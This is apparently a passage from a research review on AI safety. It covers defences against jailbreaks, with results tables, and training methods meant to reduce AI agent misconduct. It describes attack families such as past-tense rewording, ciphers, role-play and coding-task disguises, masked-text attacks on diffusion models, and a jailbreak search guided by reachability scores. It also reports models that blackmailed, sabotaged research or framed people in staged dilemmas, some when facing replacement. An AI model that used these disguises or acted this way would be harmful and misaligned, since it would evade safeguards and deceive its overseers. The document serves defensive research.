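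Brugere and colleagues propose a method that makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, while training the model to keep giving its existing refusals and answers. After a standard edit to Qwen 2.5 7B, the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.05 with the defence and 0.80 without it. Under an automated search, the scores were 0.17 and 0.85. False refusals rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%. A model can therefore resist these edits without learning to explain its refusals any differently. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimises the direction against the defended model. After 100 steps of further training on harmful examples with a small Llama model, all seven defences scored within about 0.07 of the undefended model.

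## When the effect is lost under new wordings and attacks

Editing a model's internals takes a copy of its weights, but anyone with access to a chat window can change the words of a request. An explanation that only works for the wordings its developer tried gives little protection. Its effect can fail to carry over, or transfer, in four ways:

- Another wording of the policy: a company states the same rule in different words.
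- Another wording of the request: a user asks for the same thing in a different tense or vocabulary, perhaps with no intention of evading the rule.
- Another attack family: a defence that its developer tested on role play meets a request written in code.
- An adaptive attacker: someone studies how the defended model replies, or knows how the defence works, and revises the attack until it succeeds.

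A defence can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The self-reminder is a useful example to follow across them because many later papers use it as a baseline.

### The self-reminder across attack families

A self-reminder is a notice wrapped around the user's request. The part before the request tells the model to act responsibly and avoid harmful content, and the part after it repeats the point. The notice states a policy but doesn't name a harm category or give a reason. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. ChatGPT now runs on different models, so later tests matter more.

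The broadest recent test comes from Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreak research and ran 16 defences under the same conditions. They put each defence inside an agent, a program that lets a language model plan, use tools and store notes. For Llama 3.1 8B, they disguised 50 harmful AdvBench requests with nine attacks. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, and people checked its verdicts. The table gives attack success rates in percent. With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points.

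| Attack family | No defence | Self-reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search for readable disguises | 76 | 20 |
| Requests hidden in coding tasks | 62 | 18 |
| Nested fiction | 42 | 8 |
| Rewriting by another model, with several branches | 40 | 6 |
| Ciphers | 40 | 0 |
| Rewriting by another model, one version at a time | 22 | 6 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 22 | 0 |
| Invented examples of compliance | 2 | 0 |
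| Meaningless text found by automated search | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 34.0 | 6.4 |

A notice that mentions none of these attacks lowered the success rate of every attack that had worked more than once in 50 tries. By this measure, it transfers well across attack families. Even with the notice, though, about one request in five got through with each of the two strongest attacks.

The reminder also raised false refusals on XSTest from 8% to 22%, while the share of XSTest's plain harmful requests that received harmful help barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.0%. The reminder therefore made this model worse at telling harmful plain requests from harmless ones. Its discriminability (d') on these requests fell from about 3.4 to 2.8, if every reply that gave no harmful help counts as a refusal.

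The results are better for disguised requests. Calculated from the average attack success rate and the XSTest false refusals, d' is about 1.8 without the reminder and 2.3 with it. If the reminder had only lowered the model's threshold for refusing, by enough to produce 22% false refusals, attack success would have fallen to about 15%, but it fell to 6.4%. However, this calculation compares disguised harmful requests with plain harmless ones, so it can't show whether the model also refuses harmless requests in the same disguises.

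The trade-off depends on the model. In Qwen3.5-4B, the reminder raised false refusals only from 2.4% to 4.8% and cut help with harmful requests on XSTest from 3.7% to 1.0%. Mia and colleagues ranked it first among the defences for that model when they weighed safety, usefulness and cost together. For Llama, they ranked it below using no defence.

The reminder helped less against attacks on the agent itself. When an attack planted harmful material in the agent's memory, the reminder cut harmful final replies from 17.3% to 5.8%. Against prompts evolved automatically by another program, it cut them only from 25.0% to 19.2%. These rates are all multiples of 1/52, so the smaller drop probably amounts to three requests. Against an attack on the planning step, the rate stayed at 11.5%, and the agent still wrote unsafe plans 89% of the time. A reminder placed around the user's request may have little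 influence on text the agent writes for itself several steps later.

### The same policy in other words

Mia and colleagues also tested other additions to the prompt: an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness, an instruction to work out the user's intention first, example conversations with refusals, and text that an automated search had optimised for safety. The last two columns are rough calculations that again combine disguised harmful requests with plain harmless ones.

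| Addition to Llama's prompt | Average attack success | Most successful attack | False refusals, XSTest | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% | 2.3 | −0.37 |
| Safety before helpfulness | 6.2% | 14% | 17.6% | 2.5 | −0.30 |
| Intention first | 4.2% | 16% | 32.4% | 2.2 | −0.63 |
| Examples of refusals | 20.2% | 66% | 7.2% | 2.3 | 0.31 |
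| Optimised text | 10.0% | 64% | 57.2% | 1.1 | −0.73 |

With any of the four readable additions, the model separates harmful from harmless requests about equally well, with a d' between 2.2 and 2.5. Attack success rates range from 4% to 20% mainly because the additions differ in how readily they make the model refuse. The optimised text lowered the average attack success rate but made the model worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. The model refused more than half of the harmless requests, so some of the apparent robustness comes from refusing more often overall.

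A plainer statement of the policy can have almost no effect. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a system prompt with instructions to refuse anything harmful, illegal, unethical or against policy. When requests were hidden in coding tasks, attack success fell only from 58.0% to 56.8%. In Mia and colleagues' test of the same model and attack, the self-reminder lowered it from 62% to 18%. The second half of the self-reminder comes after the coding task, which could explain the difference, but the studies also used different requests, judges and surrounding software.

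Hu and Hooi also include a self-reminder among their baselines, but it is a different method, in which the model comments on its earlier replies and the comments are added to later prompts. It lowered the same rate only to 40.1%. Self-reminder results therefore can't be pooled without checking which method was used.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills in many at a time over several steps, so it can use text on both sides of a blank. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested the self-reminder on three such models with nine sets of harmful requests, most of them disguised. Each cell gives the percentage without the reminder, then with it.

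| Model | Average attack success | Past tense | Nested disguises | Partly blank text | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 63.3 / 28.4 | 50.3 / 4.6 | 100.0 / 50.6 | 97.1 / 94.9 | 12.2 / 20.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 61.1 / 26.6 | 45.7 / 3.4 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 97.1 / 95.4 | 10.0 / 20.6 |
| Dream-7B | 44.3 / 13.9 | 9.7 / 0.6 | 100.0 / 8.9 | 94.3 / 89.1 | 28.3 / 27.5 |

The reminder also worked on a kind of model it wasn't designed for, and in Dream-7B it did so without adding false refusals. But it failed against the attack that gives the model a partly blank text to complete. That attack exploits the way these models generate text. Nothing comparable exists for the models on which researchers developed the reminder, so an average over familiar attacks would not have revealed the failure.

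### Rewording the request

Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get past a model's refusal. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as a success if any version got a harmful answer. The attack success rate for GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, and was already 57% after one attempt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 0% to 53%. A second judge put GPT-4o's rate at 65%, so the size of the effect depends on the judge. Future-tense versions worked less well, succeeding on 61% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude.

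Llama 3 8B resisted best, but it still answered 27% of the requests once the tense had changed, despite a safety prompt listing forbidden content. It was the only model given a full policy statement like this one, which Meta had written for Llama 2. The model was not tested without the prompt, so the prompt may or may not explain its greater resistance.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of half the requests, each with the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that", and tested it on the other half. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when these refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to zero at 5%. False refusals rose from 3% to 6% at the first level and 22% at the second. Training on short refusals with no reasons can therefore stop an attack that the developer already knows about. The test of false refusals used harmless requests on similar topics that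 were not reworded into the past tense, so it would not have shown whether the model had begun to refuse ordinary questions about history.

Newer models are still somewhat vulnerable to past-tense rewording. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna gave harmful help with 26.7% of past-tense chemistry requests. In the LLaDA models, as the table above shows, the rewording succeeded about half the time without the self-reminder and less than 5% of the time with it. A general notice can evidently help against a rewording it doesn't mention.

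Small changes of wording also affect harmless requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five variants of each of 2,000 harmless prompts from three benchmarks and filtered the results to about 10,000 prompts. They put a fixed safety instruction around every prompt, so the models had a stated policy throughout. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and measured how differently the model processed them. The measure combined the distance between the words' internal representations, the difference in the probabilities the model gave the words, and the difference in how predictable the whole prompts were. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose combined score passes a threshold.

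A model's overall refusal rate doesn't determine how its refusals are distributed among similar prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both had a false refusal rate of 4.7%, and Mistral Nemo had one of 4.8%, but the confusion rate was 40.9% for Mistral 7B, 20.7% for Mistral Nemo and 0.4% for Qwen3 8B. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the prompts and had a confusion rate of 50.1%.

The confusion rate is hard to interpret. A high score means that the nearest accepted prompts differ more from the refused one in the model's own measurements. That can happen because the model refuses inconsistently, or because it accepts so few prompts that even the nearest one is far away. The filter also admitted variants that were only moderately similar to the original, so some changed the meaning slightly. A simpler measure would be how often a model gives different verdicts on two versions of the same request. That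 rate should fall if a policy statement helps the model apply a rule by its meaning.

### Encoded requests need harmless counterparts

A defended model that refuses every harmful request in a cipher may have understood them all, or it may refuse anything in a cipher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, argue that tests must include harmless requests in the same code to distinguish the two. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Each request appeared in three forms: plain, encoded in look-alike characters inside a template that announced the code, and unencoded inside the same template. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests first, then harmless ones.

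| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

All four models refused between 88% and 98% of encoded harmful requests, so they would score similarly on a benchmark made up only of such requests. But their refusal rates for encoded harmless requests ranged from 33% to 99%. Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful, and most of that change came from the template, before any text was encoded. In Qwen, the template had almost no effect, and encoding the characters caused the model to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

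Zhang and colleagues summarise each model by its harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. In a separate run, Llama's gap fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The gap is simpler than d' but can hide a change when rates are near zero. Mistral's gap fell only from 0.36 to 0.27, a drop within the margin of error in their main comparison, while its d' roughly halved, from about 2.0 to 1.0.

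Testing harmless requests also showed that Tülu 3's refusals of encoded requests became more selective during training. Its developers released the model at three stages of training. From the first stage to the last, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which alone would look like a slight loss of safety, but refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The harm gap therefore grew from 0.20 to 0.46. It grew by nearly the same amount for plain requests, so the difference in harm gap between plain and encoded requests remained about the same.

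Results vary with the code. In a second alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so its refusals still depended slightly on harm. All four models are also small by current standards. But the argument doesn't depend on these exact numbers, and it applies directly to the self-reminder, which reduced the success rate of cipher attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 40% to zero. A model that already refuses nearly all harmless text in one code could have reached zero by refusing coded text in general. Mia and colleagues' false refusal test couldn't have detected this because it used XSTest's ordinary wording.

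### Why a stated rule may not apply

A model may fail to refuse a disguised request for two reasons, even when the rule is in its prompt or it has learned the rule. It may not recognise the request as something the rule forbids. Or it may recognise the request but give more weight to something else in the prompt, such as an instruction to stay in character. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) credits a similar distinction to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who wrote that safety training fails because of mismatched generalisation or competing objectives. In mismatched generalisation, a model can understand an unusual kind of input that its safety training never covered. Competing objectives arise when being helpful conflicts with being harmless.

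There is evidence that models fail to recognize reworded harmful requests, but it is mostly indirect. Past-tense requests about hacking and fraud succeeded almost every time against most models, while those about harassment and sexual content succeeded less often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the latter contain more telltale words, which would be enough to trigger a refusal. This is consistent with refusals that depend on particular words, so that a model fails to recognize a harmful request without them.

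Hazimeh and colleagues come closer to measuring recognition. They trained one simple classifier on LLaDA-8B's internal representation of the prompt and another on its representation of the still-blank reply. The partly blank texts succeeded 63.4% of the time when the prompt classifier screened requests, but 6.3% of the time when the reply classifier did. The sign of harm was weak in the prompt representation and much stronger in the reply representation.

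But a classifier's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. In Dream-7B, nested disguises succeeded at least 87% of the time whichever classifier screened them, but only 8.9% of the time with the self-reminder. The reminder doesn't describe what the disguise conceals, so the model must have worked that out or at least treated the disguise as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether information about harm is lost in encoded requests or just unused. They tried to settle this by examining model internals but withdrew the result.

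There is more direct evidence that a model can recognise a rule and still break it. OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its policies, yet past-tense requests succeeded against o1-preview 78% of the time. When they succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning often included an acknowledgement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was about history. Its answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models, so the reasoning may have limited the harm without producing a refusal. Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models also usually described a request as harmful before finding a reason to help.

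Hu and Hooi's defence relies on a separate decision step to enforce its rules. After a successful attack, the system writes and stores a rule describing the disguise, such as nested role play. When a later request uses the same disguise, the system retrieves the rule, and the decision step chooses whether to answer, refuse softly or refuse outright. On requests hidden in coding tasks, the full system reduced attack success on Llama 3.1 8B to 1.9%. When Hu and Hooi removed the decision step and gave the model the retrieved rule as a reminder, it often still complied. Supplying every stored rule at once also worked poorly.

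The reminder version named the disguise used in the prompt, so those failures are unlikely to have happened because the model didn't recognize it. But the full system succeeds largely by dictating the refusal, including its opening words, so its success doesn't show that a better explanation would have made the model refuse. Once it had stored rules for four attacks, the full system also raised false refusals on XSTest from 3.6% to 9.6%, because it mistook harmless phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks.

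The two explanations probably apply to different disguises. Zhang and colleagues' RATIONAL experiment is consistent with this, since practice in reasoning about harmless requests protected against changes of style much better than against persuasion. A more detailed rule could help a model recognise a paraphrase, but when another instruction outweighs the rule, the rule's priority is likely to matter more than its detail.

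### Training the same refusal across disguises

Instead of explaining the rule, a developer can train a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. This is consistency training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) introduce a version of it in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. It starts with two copies of a model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that changes. The student gets a harmful request in a role-play disguise and writes a reply. The teacher gets the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. For token *t*, the training signal is

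δ_t = log P_student(token *t* | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(token *t* | plain request, earlier tokens)

If the student begins to comply, the teacher assigns its words a very low probability, so δ is large and training makes those words less likely for the student. "On-policy" means that the student always learns from replies generated by its current version. In the older offline version, the teacher writes its refusals once and the student learns to copy them. Neither version needs a policy or a rationale, although the refusals may contain reasons if the teacher tends to give them.

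Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests with role-play disguises and tested them on different requests. The tests used a fixed set of disguises and an adaptive attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning separately against each target. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request, could revise them after seeing the target's replies, and needed only one success. The table gives attack success rates before and after on-policy training.

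| Model | Fixed disguises | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% / 0.0% | 95% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% / 0.0% | 100% / 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% / 1.1% | 94% / 0.0% |

The untrained models resisted about two-thirds of the fixed disguises but almost none of the adaptive attacks, which shows how misleading a fixed set can be. Offline training did nearly as well as on-policy training against the fixed set, where attacks succeeded at most 4.1% of the time, but it did worse against the adaptive attacker on both Qwen models. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much worse, with 16.9% and 12.0% in one place and about 12% and 4% in another. Offline training also sharply lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following tests.

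These are the strongest results against an adaptive attacker in this comparison, and they don't depend on an explanation. Kim and Kim's rationale training lowered compliance on some fixed sets of jailbreak-style prompts but was not tested against an attacker that could revise its prompts. The two approaches still need to be tested on the same models and attacks.

The attacker in the experiment with near-zero rates started from role-play examples, so the experiment tests adaptation within one attack family and provides little evidence about ciphers or persuasion. Reinforcement learning also needs some partial successes to learn from, and a target that refuses every early attempt provides almost none, so a stronger attacker might succeed where this one failed. The jailbreak training data contained only harmful requests, so a model could satisfy the training by refusing role play in general,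 just as a model can look safe by refusing every cipher. Testing the model on harmless role-play requests would show whether this had happened.

The method can also use an explanation. In a separate experiment on safety advice, the teacher's prompt contained a relevant fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, but the student's didn't. The student learned to raise such hazards without that prompt, including in subject areas left out of the training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also removes the policy from the prompt before training, but the model learns from stored examples.

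### What a refusing model can still produce

A refusal that survives every attempted attack may still be a narrow escape. Kapoor and colleagues measure how narrow by looking at the replies a model could have written. For a request *x*, the harmful reachability is the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a fixed length:

H(*x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*), summed over every harmful continuation *y*

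There are too many possible continuations to check, so they follow at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps. This gives up to 256 openings, and a judge model decides which are harmful. They applied this to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, first plain and then with 18 jailbreak templates, and took the highest value for each request.

| Model | Harmful replies at temperature zero | Reachability, plain | Reachability, worst of 18 templates |
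|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

All four models look perfectly safe when they write only their most likely reply, but their reachability on the same requests differs by a factor of about 100. Reachability also changes with the attack in ways that plain requests don't predict. The two Qwen models assign very little probability to harmful replies on plain requests, but the most of the four under the attack templates.

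The 0% for Mistral is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that the same model refused only 38% of the harmful requests in the same benchmark. Some of the other replies may have been useless or harmless, but the gap is large enough that the judge may also have missed some harmful ones. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the finding that Mistral gave no harmful replies at the start.

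To test whether reachability predicts real behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full replies for each of 540 combinations of request and template and had a different classifier judge them. In every model, combinations with higher reachability tended to produce harmful replies more often, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request made attacks succeed 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing one at random. Reachability can also guide a search for jailbreaks. On Llama, such a search and one guided by a judge's scores each succeeded in just under 60% of runs, but they found partly different jailbreaks and together covered 78.4%.

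The eight-token limit is a problem for explained refusals. "I can't help with that" fits within eight tokens, but a reply that opens with a neutral overview or a warning may not show by then whether it will help. The measure would also miss a reply that refuses first and complies later. Longer continuations would fix this but require much more computation. With that change, reachability could detect an effect that ordinary tests miss. A policy statement that lowered Mistral's value on plain requests from 0.211 to near Llama's 0.002 would have made its refusals much harder to undo by resampling, even though the rate at temperature zero stayed at 0%. Kapoor and colleagues compared models and attacks but haven't yet compared the same model with and without an explanation.

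## Teaching reasons for good conduct beyond refusals

The underlying request in a jailbreak is usually one that refusal training covered. To test whether models apply the reasons they were taught in situations much less like their training data, researchers put an AI agent in a staged dilemma, where it could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, and count how often it does. The main results don't concern refusals of harmful requests, but they include some of the clearest evidence that explanations in training data can matter.

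### The same choice with fuller reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to reduce such misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In three sets of dilemmas, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

They first had Claude generate many similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had turned down the unethical option. Training on these lowered misconduct only to 15%, even though the situations were much like the tests. They then generated new replies with an extra instruction in the system prompt and deleted that instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. The new replies also turned down the unethical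 option but discussed the ethics at greater length, and training on them lowered misconduct to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation shown to the user, and they switched off hidden reasoning in all of these datasets. The explanation is therefore part of the target reply, like a rationale in refusal training. But in the excerpts they print, the reasons come before the decision, whereas most explained refusals state the decision first. A model trained this way may also weigh its options in writing before it acts in the tests, which could account for part of the improvement.

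The experiment compares brief ethical discussion with fuller discussion, so the 15% figure is not a result for training without reasons. In the printed example from the first set of transcripts, the assistant also gives a reason for rejecting sabotage, which is that it "would compromise my integrity". The extra instruction may also have changed the replies in other ways, such as how readily the assistant deferred to people. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap, since results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

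### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Training on conversations that hardly resemble the tests produced an equally large improvement. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. In one example, the security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should set it, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

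Claude produced this dataset by writing and then improving each user message, drafting a reply under an instruction to follow its constitution, and rewriting the reply with reference to the relevant section of the constitution. The table includes versions that omit one of the rewriting steps.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right choice | 30 million | 15% |
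| Dilemmas like the tests, fuller reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, fuller reasons, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, user messages not rewritten | Not reported | 2% |
| Advice, replies not rewritten | Not reported | 19% |

The advice data had almost no effect without the final rewriting of the replies. The first drafts very probably contained reasons too, since they were advice on ethical problems written under an instruction to follow the constitution. This suggests that the quality of the reply matters a great deal and that adding just any explanation isn't enough. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewriting helped by improving the reasons or the advice itself. To separate the two, researchers could delete the reasons from the rewritten replies and train on what remains, much as Kim and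 Kim did with refusals.

Training on the advice data also generalised better than training on the test-like dilemmas. On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better overall than the models trained on either the small or the large set of dilemmas.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on advice-style conversations, the model improved on four unfamiliar tests, including one in which it played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse delusions. The researchers didn't train a version without reasons, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

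They also report that models can easily learn the wrong lesson from such data. An early dataset contained many examples in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification of an unclear request. The trained model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Kim and Kim's models similarly learned to issue warnings after a fixed "Thank you for asking!" A model can learn a habit that its training replies happen to share, even when those replies give good reasons.

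Good conduct may spread to new situations without training on replies that explain it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios, which made up 5% of its training data. According to the full paper, this significantly improved the model's results on seven of ten evaluations that differed from the training data. Rewarding ordinary helpfulness on the same conversations improved none of the ten results, so the gains came from rewarding beneficial behaviour.

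### Explaining the specification before fine-tuning

In the advice experiment, the same replies contained both the reasons and the examples of good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the two into different stages of training. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on generated documents that discuss a specification, a text that sets out how the model should behave and why. They could then give two models different documents but identical fine-tuning data.

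In one demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on politics and culture.

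Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment with six models. Documents about affordability might make a model favour cheap things whatever it learns about cheese, so they calculated an interaction:

[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

Here T is how strongly the model shows the value. The first bracket is the documents' effect on models that also had the cheese fine-tuning, and the second is their effect on models without it. A positive difference means the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese data. Of 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the difference was 0.16 for American values but −0.04 for affordability. Each result comes from a single training run, but reasons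 supplied in advance evidently don't guide later learning reliably in every model.

The effect was much larger in staged dilemmas. Li and colleagues wrote a specification that explains, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. They fine-tuned two models on simple conversations that followed the specification and included reasoning, as in deliberative alignment. They then tested the models in the role of company email agents that discover they may be replaced.

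| Model | Misconduct before training | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and got nearly the same figures. But the advantage of the documents may shrink as fine-tuning grows. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, too little for a difference to show.

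Anthropic has also used documents about Claude's constitution. These documents, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions, so they can show why it makes a choice. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

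### Rules with reasons and rules with more detail

Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding more rules, which comes closest to testing whether explaining a policy helps. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the models trained on the same amount of text for all three.

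Adding either subrules or explanations to the bare rules reduced misconduct. The two differed more in how well they prevented what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen 2.5, policy misuse occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

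This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found, in which a model argues itself into helping. Explaining a rule may make it harder for the model to argue this way because it has learned the rule's purpose as well as its wording. But the subrules also helped, so part of the benefit of explaining a rule may come from specifying it more fully.

These documents teach general principles over many pages, while a rationale in a refusal usually names one harm in a sentence or two. Even a request-specific rationale rarely explains how to weigh that harm against other aims. The results are therefore better evidence about what a developer should put in a large body of training text than about whether to add "shoplifting is theft" to a refusal.

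### Where the carry-over fails

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in fictional scenarios, a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

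On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agent tests, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making AI misconduct more prominent to the model. If so, some of the benefit in other studies could also come from the topic rather than the reasons.

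The OpenAI experiment doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because it left out the examples of good conduct that made their documents effective. They too found that documents alone achieved far less than documents followed by such examples. OpenAI's documents gave the fictional AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, but they didn't explain a specification for the model itself.

Baines and colleagues ran a harder test, with a made-up charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They trained the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%, although the model kept reciting and endorsing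 the charter about as often as before.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the increase was only from 26% to 37%.

The charter's clauses are fairly arbitrary, and the documents give little justification for them beyond the clerk's duty to apply them, so the experiment is a better test of stating rules than of explaining them. When Baines and colleagues added conflicting examples to Li and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the explained specification gave partial protection. With 2% of examples reversed, Qwen 2.5's misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been given the documents. With 20% reversed, misconduct reached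 67% even with the documents. If refusals behave similarly, reasons might slow the damage from harmful further training without preventing it.

Principles that sound related may also have unrelated effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the values was a better predictor (correlation 0.45). A developer therefore can't tell which other behaviours a principle will affect just by reading it. The models were trained on preferred replies, so training on detailed explanations might tie behaviour more closely to the stated principle.

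### From staged dilemmas to jailbreaks

The dilemmas resemble jailbreaks that offer a persuasive excuse for a harmful request more than those that hide the harm. Before training, Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, then went ahead because its goal seemed important enough. A user's excuse can have much the same effect, so training on reasons might well help there. It is less likely to help with ciphers or unfamiliar rewordings that hide the harm.

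Anthropic has found some transfer in the opposite direction, from refusals to dilemmas. When it trained a model to handle harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, the model's conduct in the dilemmas improved faster if some of the training conversations also included varied system prompts and descriptions of tools. The tools were useless for the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same. Varying the settings alone therefore helped the training carry over, which is another reason to hold variety fixed when testing explanations.

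Misconduct rates also have no companion measure like the false refusal rate, so a low rate can hide a loss of usefulness. An agent that does nothing, for example, has a misconduct rate of zero. Google DeepMind ran into this problem when some of its training made Gemini worse at using tools. A model that can no longer use a tool properly can look as if it is refusing to misuse it, and may even make up an excuse for not acting, so the researchers tested general ability separately.

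The best-known dilemmas may no longer be difficult enough to measure an improvement. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage to test a way of prompting models to reason about ethics. No model took the harmful action in any condition, even without the new prompt, so the test could not show whether the extra reasoning helped.
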